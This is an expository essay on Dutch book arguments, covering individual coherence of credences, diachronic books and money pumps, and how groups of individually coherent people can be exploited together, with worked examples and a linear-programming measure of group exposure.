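# Dutch books against groups and the coherence of their members

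## What is a Dutch book, and what does it mean to be coherent?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out, even though each bet is acceptable to the person offered it. The idea comes from the theory of probability as degree of belief, and philosophers mostly use it to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A person whose beliefs obey those laws can't be the victim of a Dutch book alone, but several such people who bet separately with the same outsider can still be certain to lose money as a group.

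Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the idea independently in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a full exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930, according to the history in *The subjective theory*. The name "Dutch book" came later. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, finds it in print by 1955, in a paper by Lehman, who credits bookmakers with the phrase, though where they got it is unknown.

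### Credences as prices

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Ramsey and de Finetti both measured credences by betting. A ticket is a bet that pays 1 unit of currency if a stated proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow should expect a rain ticket to pay 0.8 on average, so she should pay at most 0.80 for one and sell one for no less than 0.80. The standard assumption is that her credence in rain just is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a rain ticket, so her credence can be read from that price.

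She has to name that price before she learns whether she will buy or sell the bet. Otherwise, she would quote low if she were buying and high if she were selling. *The subjective theory* compares this to the stock market, where a dealer gives his honest opinion of a share only when he cannot tell whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

The other party is the bookie, an outsider who offers the bets. He knows the bettors' prices but knows no more than they do about the outcome. This limit matters because someone who has already seen how a coin landed can take money from a perfectly sensible person. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes the usual test for a guaranteed loss, which is whether the person would lose money however the rest of the world varied while their credences stayed fixed. Paying 0.50 for a ticket on heads and then seeing tails is not a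 guaranteed loss, because the coin could have landed heads.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets the following case as an exercise. A person has credence 0.6 that it is raining and credence 0.6 that it is not. A bookie sells her a ticket on each for 0.60, and a winning ticket pays 1. She spends 1.20 and gets back 1, because exactly one ticket wins, so she loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookie could buy the same two tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. He can guarantee a profit by buying or selling the tickets unless her two credences add up to 1.

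### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The rain case is an instance of the Dutch book theorem, the result that if a set of prices breaks any law of probability, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose money. The laws require that no credence be negative, that a logical truth have credence 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equal the sum of their separate credences. Susan Vineberg writes out the bets for each law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. For instance, a person with credence 0.9 in a logical truth will accept 0.90 for a ticket that must pay 1.

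A Dutch book against someone who violates the addition law takes three bets. In the example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone has credence 0.4 in *A*, 0.2 in *B* and 0.5 in "*A* or *B*", where *A* and *B* exclude each other. She buys tickets on *A* and *B* for 0.60 in total and sells a ticket on "*A* or *B*" for 0.50. The two tickets she buys together pay the same as the one she sells, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens. If her credence in "*A* or *B*" were too high, the bookie would reverse all three bets.

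De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called credences *coherent* if they allow no Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, coherent credences must obey the laws of probability. Hájek complains that people often forget to ask whether obeying those laws is enough for coherence. If everybody were open to sure losses, whether or not their credences obeyed the laws, the theorem would give nobody a reason to obey them. The converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, rules this out by showing that if a person's prices obey the laws of probability, no Dutch book exists at those prices.

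Suppose her credences form a probability function, and she accepts a bet only if those credences give it an expected gain of zero or more. The expected gain from several bets is the sum of their separate expected gains, so the whole set also has an expected gain of zero or more. If she lost in every possible outcome, the expected gain would be negative, so there must be at least one outcome in which she does not lose. Adding the expected gains uses the same probability function for every bet.

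### The geometric picture

De Finetti also described coherence geometrically, and his geometry shows the bookie which bets to offer. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains it. Given a list of propositions, a possible world makes each one true or false, so it can be written as a list of 1s and 0s. A person's credences in those propositions are also a list of numbers, so worlds and credences are points in the same space. For "rain" and "no rain", the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2). The unlucky bettor's credences, (0.6, 0.6), are not on that line.

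In general, credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the worlds. A probability function gives each world a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, which equals the weighted average of its truth values, counting 1 for true and 0 for false.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, illustrate this with three propositions: that it is warm, that it is rainy, and that it is both. Only four worlds are possible, and they form the corners of a tetrahedron. Coherent credences fill the tetrahedron. Each face corresponds to an inequality that coherent credences must satisfy and to a bet against anyone who violates it. One face corresponds to the rule that the credence in warm plus the credence in rainy, minus the credence in both, cannot exceed 1.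 Suppose someone's credences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 1.1. The bookie sells her a ticket on warm and a ticket on rainy, and buys a ticket on both from her. She pays 1.30 and receives 0.20, so she has spent a net 1.10 before the weather is known.

| World | Warm | Rainy | Both | Tickets then pay her | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −0.10 |
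| Warm and dry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Cold and rainy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |

Why does a point outside the set always permit this? Write *c* for the person's credences, *c*\* for the coherent point nearest to them, and *S* for the difference *c* − *c*\*. Let her buy tickets in the amounts listed in *S*, where a negative amount means a sale. In world *w* her gain is *S* · (*w* − *c*): for each proposition, the number of tickets times payout less price, all added up. No world can lie on *c*'s side of *c*\*, since a small step from *c*\* towards such a world would come closer to *c*, and *c*\* was already the closest. In symbols, *S* · (*w* − *c*\*) ≤ 0 for every world, and therefore

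*S* · (*w* − *c*) = *S* · (*w* − *c*\*) − |*S*|² ≤ −|*S*|².

In every world, she loses at least the squared distance between her credences and the coherent set. In the rain case, the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so *S* is (0.1, 0.1) and the loss is 0.02. Multiplying the stakes by ten turns the bets into one whole ticket on rain and one on no rain, with the familiar loss of 0.20.

A Dutch book is thus a flat boundary with the person's credences on one side and every world on the other. Mathematicians call this a separating hyperplane, and *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits de Finetti with the connection. The converse theorem says that no such boundary exists if the credences are themselves an average of worlds. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* overstates this converse by implying that a coherent person is safe even from bets that might lose and cannot win.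 Someone with credence exactly 1 in rain will pay 1 for a rain ticket, on which she can break even or lose but never gain. Her coherence protects her only from losing in *every* world.

Coherent people can also be wrong, and they can disagree with each other. Every point in the tetrahedron is equally coherent, and Ramsey and de Finetti both held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may be at different points. De Finetti used to invite the porter to join his students in posting prices on Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football.

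### Losing money across time

A person can be coherent on Monday and on Tuesday and still let a bookie profit from bets placed across the two days. The relevant rule is that someone who learns *E*, and nothing more, should take as her new credence in *A* her old conditional probability of *A* given *E*. This is her old probability of "*A* and *E*" divided by her old probability of *E*. The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting strategy against people who plan to update differently.

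Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that the morning will be cloudy and 0.4 that it will be cloudy with rain later. Her conditional probability for rain given cloud is 0.8, but she plans to move only to 0.6 if she sees cloud. Tonight the bookie sells her three bets, each at a price she thinks fair:

- for 0.40, a ticket on "cloud and rain";
- for 0.40, a bet that pays 0.80 if there is no cloud;
- for 0.10, a bet that pays 0.20 if there is cloud.

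She has paid 0.90. If the morning is clear, she collects 0.80. If it is cloudy, she collects 0.20 and the bookie buys back the first ticket, which is now a ticket on rain, at her new price of 0.60, for a total of 0.80. She loses 0.10 either way.

The strategy works only if the bookie knows the bettor's plan beforehand, so it gives a reason not to plan to break the rule but can't be used against someone who changes her mind without a plan. It also requires that the things she might learn exclude one another and cover every case. Gallow showed in 2019 that when they overlap, even people who follow the rule can lose.

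### Money pumps

Preferences can be exploitable in a similar way, even when no probabilities are involved. A money pump is a series of trades, each preferred by the agent, that leaves the agent worse off for certain. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences over three goods, who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), she starts with *A*, swaps it for *C*, swaps *C* for *B*, and then pays a small sum to swap *B* for *A*. She ends up with the good she started with and less money. In another example from the same work, a university dean has three job contracts to offer a candidate with cyclic preferences among them. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after one round the candidate has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

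A victim who sees the whole series of swaps coming might decline the first one. An earlier generation of money pumps dealt with this objection by assuming that she does look ahead, working out her last choice first and reasoning backward from there. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, think this assumes too much, since she must trust her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. They use choices where backward reasoning always recommends a move that ends the series, so their argument doesn't need that assumption.

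### Is a sure loss a sign of irrationality?

Nobody disputes the theorem, which is mathematics, but the step from "some set of bets would cost her money" to "her beliefs are irrational" is disputed, and taken literally it is weak. She can refuse to bet. There may also be no bookie, and Lewis himself remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Hájek compares the threat to the risk of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go to Venice face, but which is hardly a reason to stay away. He adds that the same theorem guarantees an incoherent person a sure *gain* if somebody offers her the other side of each bet.

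The price a person should pay for a bet can also differ from their credence. I may be nearly certain that I will buy no bets today, but I would still be silly to pay 0.90 for a ticket on it, because buying the ticket would make me lose the bet. The value of money also varies with wealth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. He might take either of two bets costing 2 dollars each but sensibly refuse to take both. Most Dutch books, however, depend on a person who accepts each bet separately also accepting them all together.

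The philosopher Brian Hedden raised a subtler worry in 2013 about the rule that ties prices to credences. Suppose the bettor with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is offered a rain ticket for 0.60. If she weighs the possible gain of 0.40 by her credence in rain and the possible loss of 0.60 by her credence in no rain, she gets 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, and she turns the ticket down. By this method she would price each ticket at 0.50, and the bookie would make nothing by selling her both. The usual rule, that she pays 0.60, treats her credence in no rain as 0.4, so part of what the argument sets out to prove is already in its premise.

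Most defenders no longer rely on the threat of losing money. They hold that the bets only reveal an inconsistency in how a person values her options, a reading the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds in Ramsey. Holding both weather tickets is the same as holding 1 in cash, but our bettor values the two tickets at 1.20 and the cash at 1. Her choice would therefore, in Ramsey's words, "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The inconsistency remains even if she refuses to bet or has no bookie to bet with.

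In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz tries to show that the fault lies in the beliefs alone. Any incoherent person could have a double with the same credences who cares only about the money in whatever deal is in front of her. The double will accept deals that together guarantee a loss. Her desires are odd but consistent, and she pursues them correctly, so the fault must lie in her beliefs, which the original person shares. Schwarz admits some unease about this argument, because a double who considers one deal at a time does not care about her total, which makes it less obvious that losing overall is a mistake by her own standards.

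The inconsistency reading also has limits. It still assumes that a person's price for several bets together is the sum of her prices for each. It also fits some violations badly. A person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard about the proof need not be valuing the same thing in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's verdict seems about right: if a person's credences guide her valuations in the way the argument assumes, incoherence is a defect in those valuations, but it may still be reasonable, all things considered, for her to tolerate it.

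## How can people who are each coherent be exploited together, and for how much?

A bookie can be certain of a profit by betting separately with two coherent people who disagree, as J. M. Ryder pointed out in *Consequences of a simple extension of the dutch book argument* (1981). The proof that a coherent person is safe from a Dutch book adds up the expected gains from all her bets using a single probability function, so it doesn't cover two people whose probability functions differ.

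Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate Ryder's observation with an election. John has credence 0.25 that Donald Trump will win re-election, and Patrick has credence 0.15. Alice sells John a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if Trump wins, and buys an identical ticket from Patrick for $15. If Trump wins, she collects $100 from Patrick and gives it to John. If he loses, neither ticket pays, so she keeps $10 either way. This is arbitrage, because John and Patrick are like two small markets with different prices for the same asset, and Alice buys in the cheaper one and sells in the more expensive one.

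### A couple out shopping

The best-known case comes from David Christensen's 1991 paper "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs", which Easwaran and Stern quote in full in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen imagines shopping with his wife. His credence in rain today is 0.25 and hers is 0.5. A bookie offers him a bet on which the bookie wins $3 if it rains and pays out $1 if it doesn't. Christensen thinks this is fair and accepts. The bookie then finds his wife and offers her an even $2 bet, which the bookie wins if it stays dry. She thinks that is fair too.

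| Weather | Husband | Wife | Couple | Bookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 | +$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 | +$1 |

Both have judged their own bets correctly. The husband's expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and his wife's is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The bookie is in effect buying four rain tickets from the husband at $0.25 each and selling four to the wife at $0.50 each. If it rains, the husband owes the bookie the same amount that the bookie owes the wife, so the bookie keeps the $1 difference in price whether or not it rains.

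Neither spouse is certain to lose, but their combined money is sure to fall. Whatever the weather, one of them comes out ahead. If they kept their money separate, the husband might be happy with a dry day. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, notes that joint finances turn the bookie's sure gain into a sure loss for both.

The two also agree about what the pair of bets is worth. By the husband's credences, his wife's bet has an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −$1. By hers, his bet has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −$1. Either of them would have turned down the pair, but the bookie shows each of them only one bet. Philosophers agree that the bookie gains $1, but disagree about whether the couple are irrational.

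The same loss can occur without a bookie. Easwaran and Stern describe two congressmen of the same party, Paul and Mitch. Paul has credence 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and Mitch has credence 1/3. Paul takes a political action that will gain the party 1 point in the polls if the market rises and lose it 2 if the market falls. Mitch takes another that will gain the party 1 point if the market falls and lose it 2 if the market rises. Each man's action has an expected value of zero by his own credences, but the two actions together lose the party a point whether the market rises or falls.

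### Consensus

A group satisfies Consensus if a single probability function matches every credence of every member. In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew (2022) states that a group violates Consensus if and only if some set of bets, each acceptable to the member who is offered it, loses the group money in every possible outcome. A group of one satisfies Consensus exactly when its only member is coherent, so the ordinary Dutch book theorem and its converse are a special case.

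Pettigrew thinks the result shouldn't surprise anyone who accepts the Dutch book argument for one person. Coherence requires a person to have the same credence in any two logically equivalent propositions, which always have the same truth value. If she doesn't, a bookie can buy a ticket from her on the one she thinks less likely and sell her a ticket on the other. The bookie can make the same trade with the couple, because the husband thinks a proposition unlikely and his wife thinks the same proposition as likely as not. He buys a ticket on it from the husband and sells one to the wife.

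Consensus requires more than agreement on the questions that members share. In Pettigrew's example, one person has credence 0.6 that it will be rainy tomorrow, and another has credence 0.8 that it will be rainy and windy. If these are their only opinions, each person is coherent and there is no proposition on which they differ. But no probability function assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.8 to rain and wind. The bookie buys a rain ticket from the first person for 0.60 and sells a rain-and-wind ticket to the second for 0.80, which gives him 0.20 up front.

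| Weather | Bookie collects | Bookie pays | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Rain, no wind | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A bookie can exploit coherent people together by splitting among them bets that would guarantee a loss for one incoherent person. Easwaran and Stern imagine three friends in 2018 discussing whether NASA's next Mars rover will launch and whether it will land safely. The first has credences of 0.4 in the launch and 0.3 in the landing, and the second has 0.9 and 0.6. The third has 0.4 and 0.6, which is incoherent because the rover can't land unless it launches. Easwaran and Stern remark that he shares each of his credences with somebody rational. Their bookie pays him $45 to take on a bet that will cost him $100 if the rover launches, and charges him $55 for one that pays $100 if it lands. He is down $10 and can't win the second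 bet without losing the first, so he loses at least $10. The bookie could guarantee the same $10 without him by making the launch bet with the first friend and the landing bet with the second.

A group can violate Consensus even if every pair of its members satisfies it. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and three people each have credence 0.5 in a different horse and no other opinions. Any two of them satisfy Consensus, since the probabilities could be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but all three together violate it because their credences add up to 1.5. A bookie can sell each of them a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if their horse wins, taking in 1.50 and paying out 1 whichever horse wins.

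### The proof

Pettigrew's proof uses the same geometry that works for one person. It treats all the members' credences as the coordinates of a single point, which for the Christensens is (0.25, 0.5). Each possible world is also a point, with a proposition's truth value repeated for every member who has a credence in it, so the rainy world is (1, 1) and the dry one is (0, 0). Generalising a result of de Finetti's, Pettigrew shows that a group satisfies Consensus exactly when its point is a weighted average of the worlds' points. The weighted averages of (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the points on the diagonal between them, where husband and wife have the same credence. If the couple have opinions only about rain, every point in the square represents two people who are each coherent, but they can avoid being exploited together only if their point is on the diagonal.

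When the group's point *c* lies outside the set of averages, a flat boundary separates it from every world. The bookie then finds his bets from *c*\*, the nearest point in the set, as he does against one person. For the husband and wife, *c*\* is (0.375, 0.375) and *S* = *c* − *c*\* is (−0.125, 0.125), so he sells and she buys. Together they lose |*S*|² = 0.03125 in both worlds. Multiplying the stakes by 32 gives the four tickets each and the $1 loss in Christensen's story.

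Pettigrew assumes that people must accept a bet only if its price is strictly better than the price their credence makes fair. The bookie could therefore pay the husband $1.10 for his four tickets instead of $1, charge the wife $1.90 instead of $2, and still keep 80 cents. Because his profit is at least some fixed positive amount in every world, he can always give a little of it back to each member and keep the rest.

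Conversely, suppose one probability function *q* matches everybody's credences. Then the group cannot be Dutch-booked, for the same reason that one coherent person cannot. Every bet that any member accepts has an expected gain of zero or more under *q*, so the bets together cannot guarantee a loss. This holds however many people there are and however the bookie distributes his bets among them.

*De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) states the theorem for one set of prices using a table with a row for each world and a column for each bet. Each entry is the gain or loss on a unit stake, so choosing stakes for the columns gives a total for each row. Either some choice of stakes makes every row a loss, or some set of weights on the rows makes every column average out to zero, and those weights are the probabilities. The theorem extends easily to groups because adding a member only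 adds columns to the table.

### Putting a size on the loss

The theorem shows that a group can face a certain loss but not how large that loss is, because it grows with the size of the bets. The Christensens lose $1 with tickets worth $4 and would lose $1,000 with tickets worth $4,000, though their opinions are the same in both cases. A useful measure therefore has to cap the stakes or divide the loss by them.

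The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of this kind in the early 2000s to compare incoherent individuals. One of them divides the guaranteed loss by the sum of all the stakes. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* applies this measure to Joshua, who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A bookie buys a ticket on each outcome from him for 0.40 in total, and one of the tickets pays 1 however the coin lands. Joshua loses 0.60 on stakes totaling 2, a rate of 0.30. Schervish and his colleagues also considered dividing by the largest single stake, which gives 0.60.

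The philosopher Julia Staffel favours this alternative, with the stake of each bet capped at 1. The choice matters when a group has more than one disagreement. Suppose a second couple, whose credences in some unrelated proposition differ by 0.10, join the Christensens, whose credences differ by 0.25. The bookie can make 0.35 by trading one ticket with each of the four people. But he gets the best return per unit staked by ignoring the second couple, since 0.25 on two tickets is a better rate than 0.35 on four. Dividing by the sum of the stakes therefore gives 0.125 with or without the second couple, whereas with a cap on each bet, adding them raises the total from 0.25 to 0.35.

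De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, connect the capped measure to a distance. The Manhattan distance between a person's credences and some coherent credences in the same claims is the sum of the absolute differences between them. The largest loss that a bookie can guarantee with stakes of at most 1 is the Manhattan distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. De Bona and Staffel credit this result to De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. The result connected work by computer scientists, who had been measuring how far a set of probability statements is from consistency, with separate work by philosophers, who had been measuring how much money an incoherent person could lose.

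Other limits on the bookie's stakes correspond to other distances. If he may stake at most 1 in total, his best guaranteed profit is the largest single difference, with *q* chosen to make that difference as small as possible. If the squares of his stakes may add up to at most 1, that profit is the ordinary straight-line distance, the length |*S*| from the geometric proof. The Christensens' case shows how the three distances compare, as does a group that adds a second couple with exactly the same credences about the same rain.

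| Limit on the bookie | Distance to the nearest *q* | One couple | Two such couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes sum to 1 | Largest single difference | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Squared stakes sum to 1 | Straight-line | 0.177 | 0.25 |
| Each stake at most 1 | Sum of differences | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first row suits a bookie who is short of capital and wants the best return on it. The last row seems the most natural for a group, because each member decides separately how much to stake, and a bookie who has finished with one couple can go on to the next. Easwaran and Stern also apply distance measures to groups. They propose that people who share an aim but can't share enough information to become perfectly coherent together should get as close to joint coherence as they can.

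Konek warns against reading too much into the size of a sure loss, and again uses Joshua as his example. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He can choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and a riskier one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he rightly picks the riskier option, which is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8. If he then reduces his sure loss by moving both credences towards 0.5, he will switch to the worse option once his credence in heads passes 1/3, so he becomes harder to exploit but makes a worse decision. The same can happen to a group. If the Christensens both moved their credence in rain to 0.99 on a day when the chance of rain was 0.25, no bookie could be certain of taking anything from them, but they would make many bad decisions about umbrellas and picnics.

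### Group exposure

Group exposure is the largest profit a bookie can guarantee by buying or selling at most one ticket per proposition with each member, at prices equal to that member's credences. He may trade fractions of a ticket. If members insist on prices slightly better for them than their credences, he can get as close to the full amount as he likes but can't reach it.

De Bona and Staffel prove nothing about groups, but their result carries over easily. They let a person have credences in sentences, so that she may give different credences to two sentences with the same meaning. The husband's credence and the wife's could therefore be one confused person's credences in "it will rain" and "rain will fall". The bookie's profit depends on the prices and the payouts and not on how many people he is dealing with. Group exposure is therefore

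*E* = min over *q* of Σ |*c*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The sum has one term for each credence of each member, where *c*ᵢ is the credence and *q*ᵢ is the probability that *q* gives to the same proposition. The minimum is over all probability functions *q*, but every term has to use the same *q*.

To derive this, let *S* list the number of tickets the bookie sells for each of these credences. Every entry is between −1 and 1, and a negative entry means he buys. In world *w* his profit is *S* · (*c* − *w*), the prices minus the payouts. He wants to maximize his smallest profit across worlds.

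He can't get more than the formula allows. For any probability function *q*, a profit he is guaranteed in every world can't be greater than his average profit according to *q*, which is *S* · (*c* − *q*). That average is largest when he sells a full ticket wherever a member's credence is above *q* and buys one wherever it is below, which gives him Σ |*c*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. Since this limit holds for every *q*, *E* can't be higher than the smallest of these sums.

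That he can actually reach the lowest ceiling follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. A linear programme is the problem of making some linear quantity as large or as small as possible under linear constraints. The bookie's problem can be written as one: choose *S* and a number *v* so as to maximise *v*, subject to

- *S* · (*c* − *w*) ≥ *v* for every world *w*;
- −1 ≤ *S*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every credence.

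Every such problem has a dual, a minimisation problem with one variable for each constraint of the original. The theorem guarantees that if one of the two has a best solution, so does the other, and their values are equal. Here the constraint for each world becomes a nonnegative weight on that world. The weights must sum to 1, because *v* appears once in every one of those constraints, and so they define a probability function *q*. The two limits on each *S*ᵢ become two nonnegative amounts *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and the dual problem is to minimise Σ (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) subject to

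*c*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ for every credence.

So *a*ᵢ is how far the credence lies above *q* and *b*ᵢ is how far it lies below. In the optimal solution, at least one of them is zero, so their sum is |*c*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| and the total is the formula for *E*. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) splits deviations into an upward and a downward part in the same way. An absolute value isn't linear but its two parts are, so the split lets standard software compute the exposure of quite a large group.

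For the Christensens, exposure is the smallest value of |0.25 − *q*| + |0.5 − *q*|, where *q* is the probability of rain. That value is 0.25, reached at any *q* from 0.25 to 0.5. The bookie gets all of it by buying one ticket from the husband and selling one to the wife. Christensen's bookie uses stakes of $4, so he gains 4 × $0.25 = $1. Paul and Mitch's probabilities differ by 1/3, and each in effect trades three tickets, so their party loses 3 × 1/3 = 1 point.

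Since every member is coherent, any one of them could reduce their own terms in the sum to zero by supplying the *q*. The group is exposed only because it must use the same *q* for everyone.

### How large it can get

When all the members have a credence in the same single proposition, the best *q* is the median, the credence in the middle. Suppose five people have credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in rain. Their distances from 0.5 add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.1. The bookie makes this amount by buying tickets from the two lowest for a total of 0.40 and selling tickets to the two highest for a total of 1.50. He doesn't trade with the person in the middle. His profit per member is largest when half the group are certain of rain and the other half are certain of no rain, and even then it is only half a ticket's payout.

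A group can lose much more when the bets cover several propositions. Suppose ten people are each certain that a different horse will win, and a bookie sells each of them, for 1, a ticket that pays 1 if that horse wins. He takes in 10 and pays out at most 1, so together they lose at least nine tenths of their stakes.

The bookie also makes more by trading on every disagreement than by finding one combination of bets. With the two coherent friends who disagree about the Mars rover, he can guarantee himself 0.20 by trading on the launch with one and the landing with the other, at prices equal to their credences. But if he buys tickets on both events from the more doubtful friend for a total of 0.70 and sells them to the more hopeful one for 1.50, he guarantees himself 0.80, which is their full exposure.

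Adding a member never lowers a group's exposure, because the extra term in the sum can't be negative, but it may leave the exposure unchanged. De Bona and Staffel describe how an incoherent person can form an opinion on something new without becoming more incoherent, by choosing a credence that fits one of the nearest coherent sets. A newcomer can avoid raising a group's exposure in the same way. Someone who joins the Christensens with credence 0.4 in rain adds nothing to their exposure, while someone with credence 0.7 adds 0.20, the distance to the wife's 0.5.

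The exposure also depends on which propositions are on the list. If the bookie can trade tickets on "no rain" as well as on "rain", the Christensens' exposure doubles to 0.50, although they have no new disagreement. The husband's credence in "no rain" is 0.75 and his wife's is 0.5, so the bookie can collect the same 0.25 difference again. The exposures of two groups, or of one group at two times, can therefore be compared only if the list of propositions is the same.

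De Bona and Staffel's measure also covers conditional bets, which lapse and return the stake if some condition fails. A person with conditional credence *r* in *A* given *B* adds |*q*(*A* and *B*) − *r* × *q*(*B*)| to the sum. The formula then also applies to losses across time because, as Miller explains, anyone can turn a betting strategy against one person at two times into bets against two people by giving the later opinions to somebody else. Suppose the woman still has credence 0.5 in a cloudy morning and 0.4 in a cloudy morning followed by rain, but her husband now has the credence of 0.6 in rain if the morning is cloudy. Using her credences as *q*, his term is |0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5| = 0.10 and hers are zero, and no other *q* gives a smaller sum. The couple's exposure is therefore 0.10, the same amount she lost when both opinions were her own.

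## Can a group become easier to exploit when its members become more coherent?

A group can become easier to exploit when one of its members becomes more coherent. To remove an incoherence, she has to change at least one of her credences, which may move them further from the other members' credences. The bookie can then make more from the new disagreement than he used to make from her incoherence.

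Suppose Ruth and Sam each have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The bookie sells each of them a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain. He takes in 2.40 and pays out 2, so their group exposure is 0.40. A repair is any change that turns a member's incoherent credences into coherent ones. Ruth and Sam can repair their credences in many ways, and their group exposure afterward depends on which repairs they choose.

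| Ruth (rain, no rain) | Sam (rain, no rain) | The bookie's trades | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | Sells both tickets to both people at 0.60 each | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | No trades guarantee a profit | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | Sells rain to Ruth and no rain to Sam at 0.60 each; buys no rain from Ruth and rain from Sam at 0.40 each | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | The same four trades, selling at 0.90 and buying at 0.10 | 1.60 |

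If both settle on 0.5, they agree and the bookie gets nothing. But Ruth might keep her credence in rain and work out her credence in no rain from it, while Sam does the reverse. Ruth's credence in rain is then 0.6 and Sam's is 0.4. Both have reasoned sensibly and are now coherent, but the bookie makes exactly what he made before.

With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in rain, he makes four times as much. This shows that the members' coherence alone doesn't protect the pair from exploitation, but the example isn't very fair. Ruth changed her credences by 0.8 in total, when a change of 0.2 would have made her coherent. A sceptic could say that she and Sam lost money because they changed their minds about the weather, and that becoming coherent had little to do with it. The harder question is whether exposure can rise when people change their credences no more than coherence requires.

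### Incoherence and disagreement

Group exposure has two parts. The first is the profit the bookie could guarantee by dealing with each member separately. Each member's share of this part is the Manhattan distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones, by De Bona and Staffel's result. The second part comes from disagreement between members, and it can't be negative because the bookie can always exploit them one at a time.

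Once every member is coherent, only the disagreement part of the group's exposure is left. Repairing everyone therefore raises exposure exactly when it adds more to the disagreement part than the members' own incoherence contributed. Ruth and Sam start with 0.40 from incoherence and nothing from disagreement, so their exposure rises if their repairs create more than 0.40 of disagreement.

This is quick to check for a single yes-or-no question. Selling someone a no-rain ticket for 0.60 is as good for the bookie as buying a rain ticket from her for 0.40, because the two tickets together always pay 1. Each member therefore quotes two prices for rain, her credence in rain and 1 minus her credence in no rain, and she is coherent if the two are equal. Two members quote four prices between them, and the bookie sells at the two highest and buys at the two lowest. Ruth and Sam's prices are 0.6, 0.6,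 0.4 and 0.4, so he makes 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.40. After the repairs, each member's two prices are equal, and he makes twice the gap between Ruth's price and Sam's. The repairs therefore raise Ruth and Sam's exposure if they end up more than 0.2 apart on rain, and lower it if they end up closer than that.

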